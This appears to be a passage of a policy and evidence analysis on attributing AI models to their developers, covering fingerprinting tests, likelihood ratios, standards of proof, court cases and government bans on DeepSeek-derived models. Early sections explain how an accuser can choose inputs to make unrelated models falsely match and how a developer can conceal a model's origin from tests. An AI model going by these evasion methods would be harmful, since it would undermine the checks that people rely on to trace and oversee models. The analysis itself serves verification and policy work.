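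*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack to methods that compare two models' outputs in general. The accuser submits pictures so easy to classify that every competent model gets them right with great confidence, so the outputs look alike. The prompt "The capital of France is" has the same effect, but here the accuser chooses the inputs for that reason.

They measured how often three existing methods flagged independent image classifiers, before and after the accuser chose the pictures. All three methods had caught all 12 fine-tuned copies in the trial. Assuming they would still do so, the likelihood ratios would be:

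| Method | Unrelated models flagged | Flagged after the attack | Likelihood ratio before | Likelihood ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | 4.0% | 15.3% | 25 | 6.5 |
| Zest | 7.6% | 29.5% | 13 | 3.4 |
| IPGuard | 30.6% | 61.8% | 3.3 | 1.6 |

A judge who started from even odds and didn't know about the attack would take a match from Zest to mean a 93% chance of copying, when the correct figure would be 77%.

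Shao and colleagues respond by making the owner commit to a result in advance. The owner picks a pattern, such as a company logo reduced to a grid of 256 black and white squares, then adjusts the test pictures slightly until its model's outputs, converted into black and white, reproduce the pattern. The owner registers the model, the pictures and the pattern with a trusted third party. To check a suspect model, the third party runs the pictures through that model and counts the squares that differ from the pattern.

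An unrelated model should get about half of the 256 squares wrong. A model counts as a match if it gets 80 or fewer wrong, which an unrelated model would do less than once in a billion tests if each square were a coin toss. The reused models in the trial got at most 23% wrong. None of the 144 comparisons with independent models produced a false alarm, and accusers who tried to make their pictures work on other people's models had almost no success.

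The once-in-a-billion figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the squares behaving like coin tosses, and a dishonest accuser deliberately chooses pictures for which they don't. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof against false claims. The 144 comparisons involved only 48 models, and even 144 independent trials couldn't rule out a false-positive rate of about 2%. Most of the models were small image classifiers, and the only language models were GPT-2 and BERT, which are very small by current standards. The trusted registry doesn't exist yet, although Shao and colleagues suggest that patent offices or AI regulators could run one.

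*iSeal* (2025) objects to fingerprints extracted after training because anyone with access to the model can extract similar features and claim to own it. It proposes instead that the owner build a secret signature into the model during training. That might protect a company that prepares for theft, but it doesn't help identify a stealth release or a model that is already public.

An easier defence, which needs no registry, is for the accused developer to ask the judge to run the accuser's test on several models that nobody believes the accuser made. If they match too, the evidence is worthless. Sionic AI ran a similar check when it added a Microsoft model to its comparison of Solar Open and GLM.

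### When the developer hides the link

A developer who conceals a model's origin makes tests less likely to detect it. This weakens the evidence from a failure to match much more than the evidence from a match. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Lantern Alpha started from one of 40 open models, and the 85% test finds no match. If the detection rate is still 85%, the chance falls to 13%. If concealment has cut the detection rate to 40%, the chance falls only to 38%. A match at that lower detection rate would still have a likelihood ratio of 40, provided the false-positive rate stayed at 1%.

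Researchers usually measure detection rates on models whose developers weren't hiding anything. An analyst should therefore use a lower rate when the developer had both the motive and the skill to hide the model's origin, and should state that adjustment in the report.

Developers can also leave clues that point to somebody else. A clue that is easy to fake, such as the name a model gives itself, should be assigned a fairly high probability if another developer wanted to mislead people, which brings its likelihood ratio closer to 1. Clues that are hard to fake, such as agreement across billions of weights, keep most of their value as evidence.

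### Words for the strength of evidence

Forensic experts normally report the likelihood ratio and leave the posterior probability to the court, which has heard the other evidence. NIST, the American standards agency, quotes a European guideline to the same effect. An expert who says "this match is 85 times more probable if the model is a copy" does not mean that the model is 85 times more likely to be a copy than not. Lawyers call confusing these two claims the prosecutor's fallacy, and the Forensic Science Regulator recommends standard wording to warn the court about it.

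Many experts add a verbal description, but the same number can sound quite different on different scales:

| Likelihood ratio | Example | Forensic Science Regulator | SWGDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lantern Alpha's token counts | Between "no more probable" and "slightly more probable" | Limited support |
| 9 | Token counts and the outage | Slightly more probable | Limited support |
| 85 | A flag from the 85% test | More probable | Limited support |
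| 5,000 | A much stricter test | Very much more probable | Moderate support |

SWGDAM wrote its scale for DNA, where a laboratory can report a likelihood ratio of 23 billion, so its lowest category above "uninformative" covers everything from 2 to 99. It chose that category partly because misleading support for a false claim is most common there. The Regulator's wording also differs from that of ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), an international standard published seven months earlier. An analyst should give the number, name the scale and show it in full. Readers shouldn't infer a number from the words.

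The number should be no more precise than the data behind it. The Regulator asks for two significant figures when an expert has a large, relevant dataset and the ratio is at least 10, but only an order of magnitude when the data are limited. An expert who relies on experience alone should say so in the report and give no number. The 0.6 and 0.2 for Lantern Alpha are an analyst's guesses, so in a real report the analyst should call the evidence weak and explain where the guesses came from.

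Very large likelihood ratios deserve suspicion too. A comparison of weights can produce a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, but people mislabel files, as apparently happened with one of the Pythia models. If one comparison in 10,000 gives a false match because somebody loaded the wrong file, the ratio can't be more than 10,000, whatever the p-value.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which alternative the analyst compares the claim with. The agreement between the two 1.4-billion-weight Pythia models looks like strong evidence of descent if the alternative is a random unrelated model, but not if the alternative is a separate model trained on nearly the same data. The accused usually proposes the alternative. When the accused stays silent, as the developer of a stealth release does, the Regulator tells experts to construct a reasonable alternative, state that they did so and offer to revisit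 it. A vague alternative such as "somebody else did it" tends to make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts do have to state a probability, because the officials who read their reports want a conclusion. American agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. ODNI is the office that oversees the agencies, and the directive assigns a range to each term:

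| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the sources and reasoning behind a judgement are. Two analysts might both give Corvane 75%, but one who carefully studied 30 earlier releases would have better grounds for confidence than one who spent an afternoon reading a forum. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. When Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that three Chinese companies had distilled Claude, it gave no probability, so readers had to guess how much doubt remained.

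The distinction between probability and confidence is hard to apply. According to a National Intelligence University paper (2024), which uses information up to April 2019, ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels, and agencies used different criteria for them. In the paper's imaginary example, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it almost certainly will, because poor evidence doesn't justify near certainty. The paper also reports an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate". A sentence explaining why the evidence is good or bad is more useful than the label.

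An attribution report also needs a separate statement for each of the five claims about a model's origin. The Regulator similarly distinguishes between where a trace came from, what somebody did and whether it was a crime, and asks experts to make clear which they are addressing. A match between two models' weights shows only where a trace came from.

### A report on Lantern Alpha

Suppose the analyst has the token counts for all 240 strings and the failed search through 40 open models, but there has been no outage. A short report could read:

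> Corvane is likely to have developed Lantern Alpha (about 75%). Four other named companies account for about 15%, and a developer nobody has named for about 10%. Confidence is low because the judgement depends on one kind of evidence, the token counts, and on starting probabilities that other analysts might set differently. Lantern Alpha is unlikely to derive from any of the 40 open models in the comparison (about 38%). That estimate assumes an even chance before the test and a detection rate of 40%. Confidence in it is also low, because the test's error rates come from much smaller models and the developer may have concealed a link. Lantern Alpha almost certainly uses Corvane's published vocabulary or a close variant of it. Confidence in this is high, because all 240 strings gave the expected counts, including long Finnish and Tamil words that other vocabularies split differently. The evidence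 doesn't show what text the model learned from, which model, if any, served as a teacher, or which chips or data centre the developer used for training. No company has commented. The main alternative is that another developer adopted Corvane's vocabulary. Evidence that many laboratories use it would lower the 75%, and an independent clue of similar strength would raise it to about 90%.

The analysts are almost certain about the vocabulary but much less certain about the company. The headline "analysts almost certain about Lantern Alpha" would hide that difference, so the developer's name and its 75% probability should come first and stay together.

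Ideally, the person running the tests would not know which company is the main suspect. The Regulator wants experts to see only the information their task requires, so a tester could compare models labelled A to F without hearing the rumours about Corvane. A colleague could then combine the results with the prior probabilities. This prevents the rumours from counting twice, once in the prior and again in the tester's reading of an ambiguous result.

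Stealth releases are unusually good for checking such reports because the developer often comes forward within days. Analysts could record their probabilities beforehand and see how often they were right. Of 20 claims given a 75% probability, about 15 should be true, but anything from 11 to 19 would be unsurprising, so it would take many releases to tell whether an analyst's record reflected care or luck.

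## Setting the standard of proof for acting

A 75% probability that Corvane built Lantern Alpha might be enough for a bank to keep its code out of the model, but a government would need stronger evidence to fine Corvane. How much proof officials need depends on what they intend to do and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

### The cost of each kind of error

Let p be the probability that an accusation is true. If officials act and the accusation is false, their mistake has a cost, C_fp (for false positive). If they hold back and the accusation is true, that mistake has a different cost, C_fn (for false negative). On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_fp and holding back costs p × C_fn, so acting is cheaper when

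(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < p × (C_fp + C_fn), so officials should act when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose the purchasing officer suspects that Marlin descends from a banned model. Pausing the purchase for a month would cost €20,000 in delays if the suspicion is wrong. Going ahead would cost €180,000 if it is right, because the ministry would have to remove the model later. The threshold for pausing is therefore a 10% probability that the suspicion is right, or 20,000 / (20,000 + 180,000).

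Now suppose a government is considering sanctions against a foreign laboratory. Sanctions on an innocent laboratory would cost €900 million in lost trade and retaliation, while sparing a guilty one would cost €100 million. The threshold for sanctions is then 90%, so a 75% probability of guilt would easily justify the pause but not the sanctions.

The threshold in odds form is C_fp to C_fn, which is 1 to 9 for the pause and 9 to 1 for the sanctions. If the prior odds are 1 to 99, officials need a likelihood ratio of 11 to justify the pause and 891 to justify the sanctions. A flag from the 85% test, which has a ratio of 85, would justify only the pause.

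Two officials can agree about the evidence and still disagree about what to do. If one thinks that sparing a guilty laboratory would cost €450 million, the threshold for sanctions falls to 67%, so a probability of 75% is enough. It helps to argue openly about the costs, because otherwise each official may be tempted to adjust the probability instead. An official who counts only the government's own losses will also set the threshold too low, since the accused company bears much of the loss from a false accusation.

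Officials have to estimate the probability of the claim that would justify the action. Suppose they are 90% sure that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, but think that if it did, there is only a 50% chance it got them illegally rather than renting them lawfully abroad. The probability that it broke the law is then 45%, even if the weights contain clear traces of Blackwell training.

Often the best choice is to find out more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Marlin descends from a banned model, and that wrongly rejecting it would cost €60,000. On average, rejecting it costs €42,000 and buying it costs €54,000. If a laboratory could reliably settle the question for €5,000 by comparing weights, paying for the comparison would be far better than either.

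### What the law requires

Legal standards of proof rarely come with percentages, but they rise roughly as the rule suggests they should:

| Decision | Standard | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Open a US customs evasion case | Information that "reasonably suggests" evasion | Enforce and Protect Act |
| Impose interim measures in that case | Reasonable suspicion | Enforce and Protect Act |
| Find that evasion took place | Substantial evidence | Enforce and Protect Act |
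| Put a company on the US Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts | Export Administration Regulations |
| Decide an ordinary civil suit | Balance of probabilities | Common law |
| Convict somebody of a crime | Beyond reasonable doubt | Common law and, in the US, the Constitution |
| Find a state responsible for an exceptionally grave wrong | "Fully conclusive" evidence | International Court of Justice |

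The customs law has three steps because the consequences grow with each step. US Customs and Border Protection has 15 business days to decide whether to open a case. Within 90 days of opening it, the agency must decide whether there is reasonable suspicion. If there is, it postpones the final calculation of duties on the goods, an inconvenience it can reverse. The agency generally has 300 days to make a finding, which can expose the importer to penalties.

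"Substantial evidence" is a less demanding standard than it sounds. The US Supreme Court has defined it as evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. Two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same file, and a court might uphold either.

The Entity List test is looser still in one respect, because it covers companies that pose a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, as well as those already involved. Commerce could therefore list Sophgo in January 2025 without first proving in court that the company had ordered chips for Huawei. Removing a company listed by mistake is harder than adding it, because a committee of government departments adds companies by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

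In a civil suit the two errors count equally, since a wrong verdict takes from one side about what it gives the other, so the rule puts the threshold at 50%. For criminal trials, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. An intelligence judgement of "likely", which covers 55–80% on the American scale, would meet the civil threshold but not the criminal one.

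The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has twice dealt with evidence much like a model fingerprint. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid mines in Albanian waters with Albania's help. The judges held that such a serious charge required more certainty than Britain had established. They still found Albania responsible, because it had failed to warn anybody about the mines and must have known about them, given how closely it watched the channel.

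In the Oil Platforms case, decided in 2003, the United States argued that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines found in the same area had serial numbers that matched those of Iranian mines. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The serial numbers were good evidence of whose stock the mines came from, but weaker evidence of who laid the one that exploded. Similarly, a match between two models' weights is good evidence that the models share an origin, but weaker evidence of who trained the hidden one.

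A dispute over distillation is unlikely to reach this court, because both states would have to consent. But the distinction it drew in 1949 applies to the September 2026 advisory, which contains accusations against six companies and a separate judgement that the Chinese government was probably aware. "Probably" might be enough for a civil suit, but it is well short of what the court would require to hold a state responsible for a grave wrong.

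### Royal Brush and the Philippine pencils

Royal Brush Manufacturing imported pencils into the United States and declared that they came from the Philippines. Pencils from China were subject to antidumping duties, which offset unfairly low prices. In February 2018 a competitor, Dixon Ticonderoga, accused Royal Brush of sending Chinese pencils through the Philippines to avoid the duties. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided the resulting case, *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States*, in 2023.

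A customs attaché visited the Philippine factory and took photographs. His report described "a clear story line of repacked Chinese pencils" in boxes labelled as made in the Philippines. Customs officials returned in November 2018 to work out how many pencils the factory could make. They concluded that in 2018 American importers had together brought in more pencils under the factory's name than it could make in a year, so some must have come from elsewhere.

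This is good evidence, and it has the same form as calculating whether 256 chips could have trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 60 days. Both calculations are weak in that their results depend on the inputs. A factory running two shifts can make about twice as many pencils as one running a single shift, and a chip's output similarly depends on its utilisation.

Royal Brush couldn't check the inputs. Customs gave it a version of the report that left out the production figures and the percentage by which imports exceeded capacity, treating both as the factory's confidential business information. Customs also removed the photographs. When Royal Brush tried to submit evidence in reply, Customs refused it, saying the report contained no new facts. In May 2019, Customs found that Royal Brush had evaded duties.

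The Court of International Trade told Customs to provide summaries. The agency replaced the photographs with descriptions such as "photo of sign" and "photo of a different sign", and each missing figure with the word "number" or "no". The court accepted this. Royal Brush appealed, and in July 2023 the Federal Circuit ruled in its favour.

The appeal judges held that due process includes "the right to know what evidence is being used against one". The government had argued that no statute let Customs show an importer confidential business information under a protective order, which lets someone see evidence if they keep it secret. The judges found this argument untenable, since it would let the government escape a constitutional duty by failing to write a procedure, and held that Customs could issue such orders on its own authority. Royal Brush didn't have to show that seeing the figures would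 have changed the outcome.

The court sent the case back so that Royal Brush could see the figures and photographs and answer them. It did not find that the pencils were Philippine, and it left open whether the evidence was strong enough. The ruling soon affected other cases. Trade Law Daily's *US Asks CAFC for Remand* (2023) reports that the government asked to reconsider a case against plywood importers so that the importers could have access to confidential information. Trade Law Daily's *CAFC Grants US Remand Request in EAPA Case* (2024) reports that the court granted a similar request in a case about a cabinet importer.

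### Evidence the accused cannot see

Like the factory's production figures, Anthropic's server logs are a private company's confidential records, which may be perfectly accurate but which the accused can't test. If a US agency penalised MiniMax in a similar proceeding based on those logs, and MiniMax had the same constitutional rights as Royal Brush, the agency would have to let MiniMax examine them. The agency could limit access to MiniMax's lawyers and outside experts, who might find that an account belonged to another customer of a reseller. That limit would address much of Anthropic's reasonable concern about exposing its defences.

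Classified intelligence is different. The Federal Circuit noted an exception for state secrets and national security, citing *Ralls*, a 2014 case about a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The court there held that the company was entitled to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but not to the classified evidence. An official who says that DeepSeek trained V4 in Inner Mongolia, but declines to say how the government knows, could be relying entirely on classified evidence.

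Chinese laboratories may be unable to claim this right. US courts have generally required a foreign organisation to have property or a presence in the country before it can claim due process, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The Commerce Department could therefore probably put a laboratory on the Entity List using evidence that the laboratory never sees.

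Even where the law allows secret evidence, officials should give it less weight when nobody outside the accusing organisation has tried to refute it. In the Korean dispute over Solar Open, others could test Seok-hyun Ko's accusation against Upstage because both models' weights were public. If Ko had announced a match but kept the weights and the method secret, Upstage could only have denied it.

If an agency can't disclose its evidence to the accused, it could still ask independent reviewers with security clearance to argue the other side. They could at least check whether the logs support the link between an account and a company. Public evidence also has value to a government beyond its technical quality. The trace of Blackwell chips in V4-Flash can support an official accusation without exposing an informant, and DeepSeek can run the same search itself.

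### Fingerprint tests as expert evidence

Before an expert gives an opinion in a US federal trial, the judge has to decide whether the method is reliable enough to be heard. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert* (1993) the Supreme Court suggested some questions for judges to consider:

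- whether anybody can test the method, and has
- whether other specialists have reviewed and published it
- what its error rate is
- whether standards control how experts use it
- whether specialists generally accept it

A comparison of weights should be admissible as expert evidence, because the permutation test by Zhu and colleagues has a false-positive rate that follows from its design, and the other side's expert can repeat it on the same files. The judge would probably admit an opinion that Miqu and Llama 2 share weights, but exclude an opinion based only on that evidence that Mistral did the further training.

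Query-based tests are more doubtful when the models are large. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who applied error rates from trials on small models to a 671-billion-weight model would invite that objection. Results from large models of known ancestry would narrow the gap.

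The method by Rawat and colleagues would probably fail if an expert offered it as proof of distillation, because it too often identified the wrong model as the teacher when the true teacher wasn't among the candidates. The similar sentences that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found in Agentaus 1 have no measured error rate. A judge might let a witness read them aloud beside DeepSeek's answers, but should be wary of an expert who gives a numerical estimate of how strongly they indicate distillation.

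Even after a court admits evidence, the other side can attack it in front of the jury. Agencies usually don't have to meet Rule 702, and neither does a minister choosing a supplier. This makes it more important that they ask similar questions voluntarily, since a company could otherwise lose its contract over a weak fingerprint that no judge has examined.

### Bans on named models

Congress has already banned some models by name. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires the Defense Department to remove from its systems any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek developed. The department must also remove AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. Contractors may not use this AI to perform defence contracts. The Secretary can waive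 these rules for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

The law is less strict with other Chinese developers. It requires the Secretary only to consider issuing guidance against their models, and contractors have to avoid those models only if the Secretary issues it. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts both groups under one heading of banned AI, which makes the outright ban look much wider than it is.

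The section doesn't mention models that other companies build from DeepSeek's weights. Applied to models with a known or suspected history, it gives these results:

| Model | Who developed it, and from what | Under the outright ban? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek, from Alibaba's weights | Yes |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Rakuten, almost certainly from a DeepSeek V3 model | Unclear |
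| Agentaus 1 | Trellis, probably from a DeepSeek model | Unclear |
| Composer 2 | Cursor, from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | No |

The natural reading of "developed by" favours Rakuten, which did the final training and released the model under its own name. The word "successor" doesn't obviously change this, because the sentence seems to require that DeepSeek developed the successor too. The opposing argument is that DeepSeek did nearly all the computing behind Rakuten's weights, so anyone who runs the model is still using AI that DeepSeek developed. If Congress was worried about behaviour hidden in the weights, the second reading serves its purpose better. Freshfields expects "successor" to raise complex questions, which Congress could have avoided by covering any model whose weights descend from DeepSeek's.

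A cautious contractor will probably assume the wider reading. Freshfields expects the department to make suppliers certify that they comply, at the risk of a suit under the False Claims Act. That law punishes false claims for government money, including those made with reckless disregard for the truth, and damages can be three times the government's loss. A supplier that certified a model without opening its configuration file might be accused of reckless disregard if the file contained "deepseek_v3".

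Broader bans are under discussion. MeriTalk describes the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill under which federal agencies would need an exemption to buy or use AI from companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has proposed a contract clause with a similar aim.

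*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the March 2026 version of GSA's clause would have prohibited all foreign AI components, including open-source ones. After heavy criticism, GSA revised it in June. The new version would require contractors to "maximize the use of" models under US jurisdiction and control, but would allow incidental foreign components that introduce no risk of foreign control. A Chinese base model would be hard to call incidental, since most of the finished model's knowledge comes from it. GSA published the clause as a draft for comment.

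### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. In the foreword, they compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen add that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because people can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

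The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a standard for documenting where models come from, and an AI bill of materials (an inventory of what went into a system). *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the bar would allow waivers in narrow circumstances.

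The investigation supports the claim that a model's origin is hard to see from outside. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the committees cite the discovery of Composer 2's base model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so a search of their invoices would not have revealed that they used Chinese models. The evidence came from asking the companies, which knew what they had downloaded.

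The comparison with Huawei is less convincing. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost at once. For those uses, waiting for better evidence does little harm, because a company can quickly remove the model later if it has to. The case for acting early is stronger for embedded systems, particularly in a power grid or a hospital, where running a model with a hidden fault for six months could be serious.

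The committees also acknowledged that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. The risk of planted behaviour remains, and a ban aimed at it would have to cover derivatives of these models, which raises problems of attribution.

### Acting on moderate evidence

A government choosing a supplier does not need the level of proof a trial would require, because a company has no general right to a contract and losing one sale does much less harm than a fine or a place on the Entity List. The seller also knows far more than the buyer. Marlin's engineers know which model they downloaded, while the officer would have to infer it from configuration files and tests. So it is reasonable to make the seller name the base model, and to produce evidence if the declaration looks doubtful.

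The government can then test the one parent model the supplier names instead of searching hundreds of possible ones. If the supplier refuses to answer, the officer has a reason to buy elsewhere, even if the refusal is weak evidence of copying.

GSA's drafts contain some pieces of such a system. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) reports that the March version would have required contractors to identify every AI system used in a contract within 30 days of winning it. Pullin and colleagues report that the June version would also require 30 days' notice before a contractor adds or replaces a model. The notice matters because developers retire models quickly. The Lowy Institute points out that Anthropic's customers must move to a successor, sometimes within months, so a declaration made at signing can soon describe a retired model.

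Industry's main objection is that the duties fall on the wrong parties. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June version (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia argued that publishers of open models can't accept duties under contracts they have never seen, so the clause would shut their models out. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to responsibility for models it doesn't control. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called the obligations on open-model developers unworkable.

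Both companies have money at stake, but the objection is sound for duties such as guaranteeing a model's behaviour. It is much weaker against a duty to declare a model's origin. Palantir may not know how a model will answer a question, but it can say which files it is running and where it got them. If the original publisher won't name the model it built on, "unknown" should be an acceptable answer. The buyer could then accept the model for summarising meeting notes but refuse it for military planning.

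The harder objection is that moderate evidence will often be wrong, and the errors will hurt the developers least able to defend themselves. Upstage refuted the accusation about Solar Open quickly because it had kept its logs and checkpoints. A university group with three engineers may not have kept any. If Korea's science ministry had expelled Upstage on the day of the accusation, it would have removed a finalist over a worthless statistic. A short pause would have done very little harm and still given Upstage time to refute the accusation.

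Bans can also suppress useful models that nobody has accused of anything. A buyer who fears penalties may reject every open model with an incomplete history, whatever country it comes from. More than 230 companies signed a July letter, which Will quotes, arguing that closed models are not inherently safe either, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Open weights made it possible to clear Upstage and to check DeepSeek's chips, so a policy that drove developers to keep their weights private would make attribution harder.

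A government should also consider the risk of retaliation before making a public accusation. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. American purchasing rules might make such restrictions more likely, though Beijing could also impose them for its own reasons. The risk of retaliation is a weaker reason not to ask a supplier a question in private.

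On balance, moderate evidence is enough to demand a declaration, order a test or delay a sensitive purchase, provided the delay has an end date. A delay that lasts a year is effectively a ban, and it harms an innocent supplier more than a short one would. Public accusations and sanctions need much stronger evidence, and the accused should have a chance to respond to it first.

Trellis is a fair test of this approach. Australia's Department of Defence could ask for an independent comparison of the company's weights with DeepSeek's before the next contract. The public evidence is more than enough to justify that request. The comparison would take Trellis perhaps a few days and would reveal nothing to its competitors. If Trellis refused, the department could reasonably buy from another supplier, but it would still lack the evidence to accuse the company of fraud.
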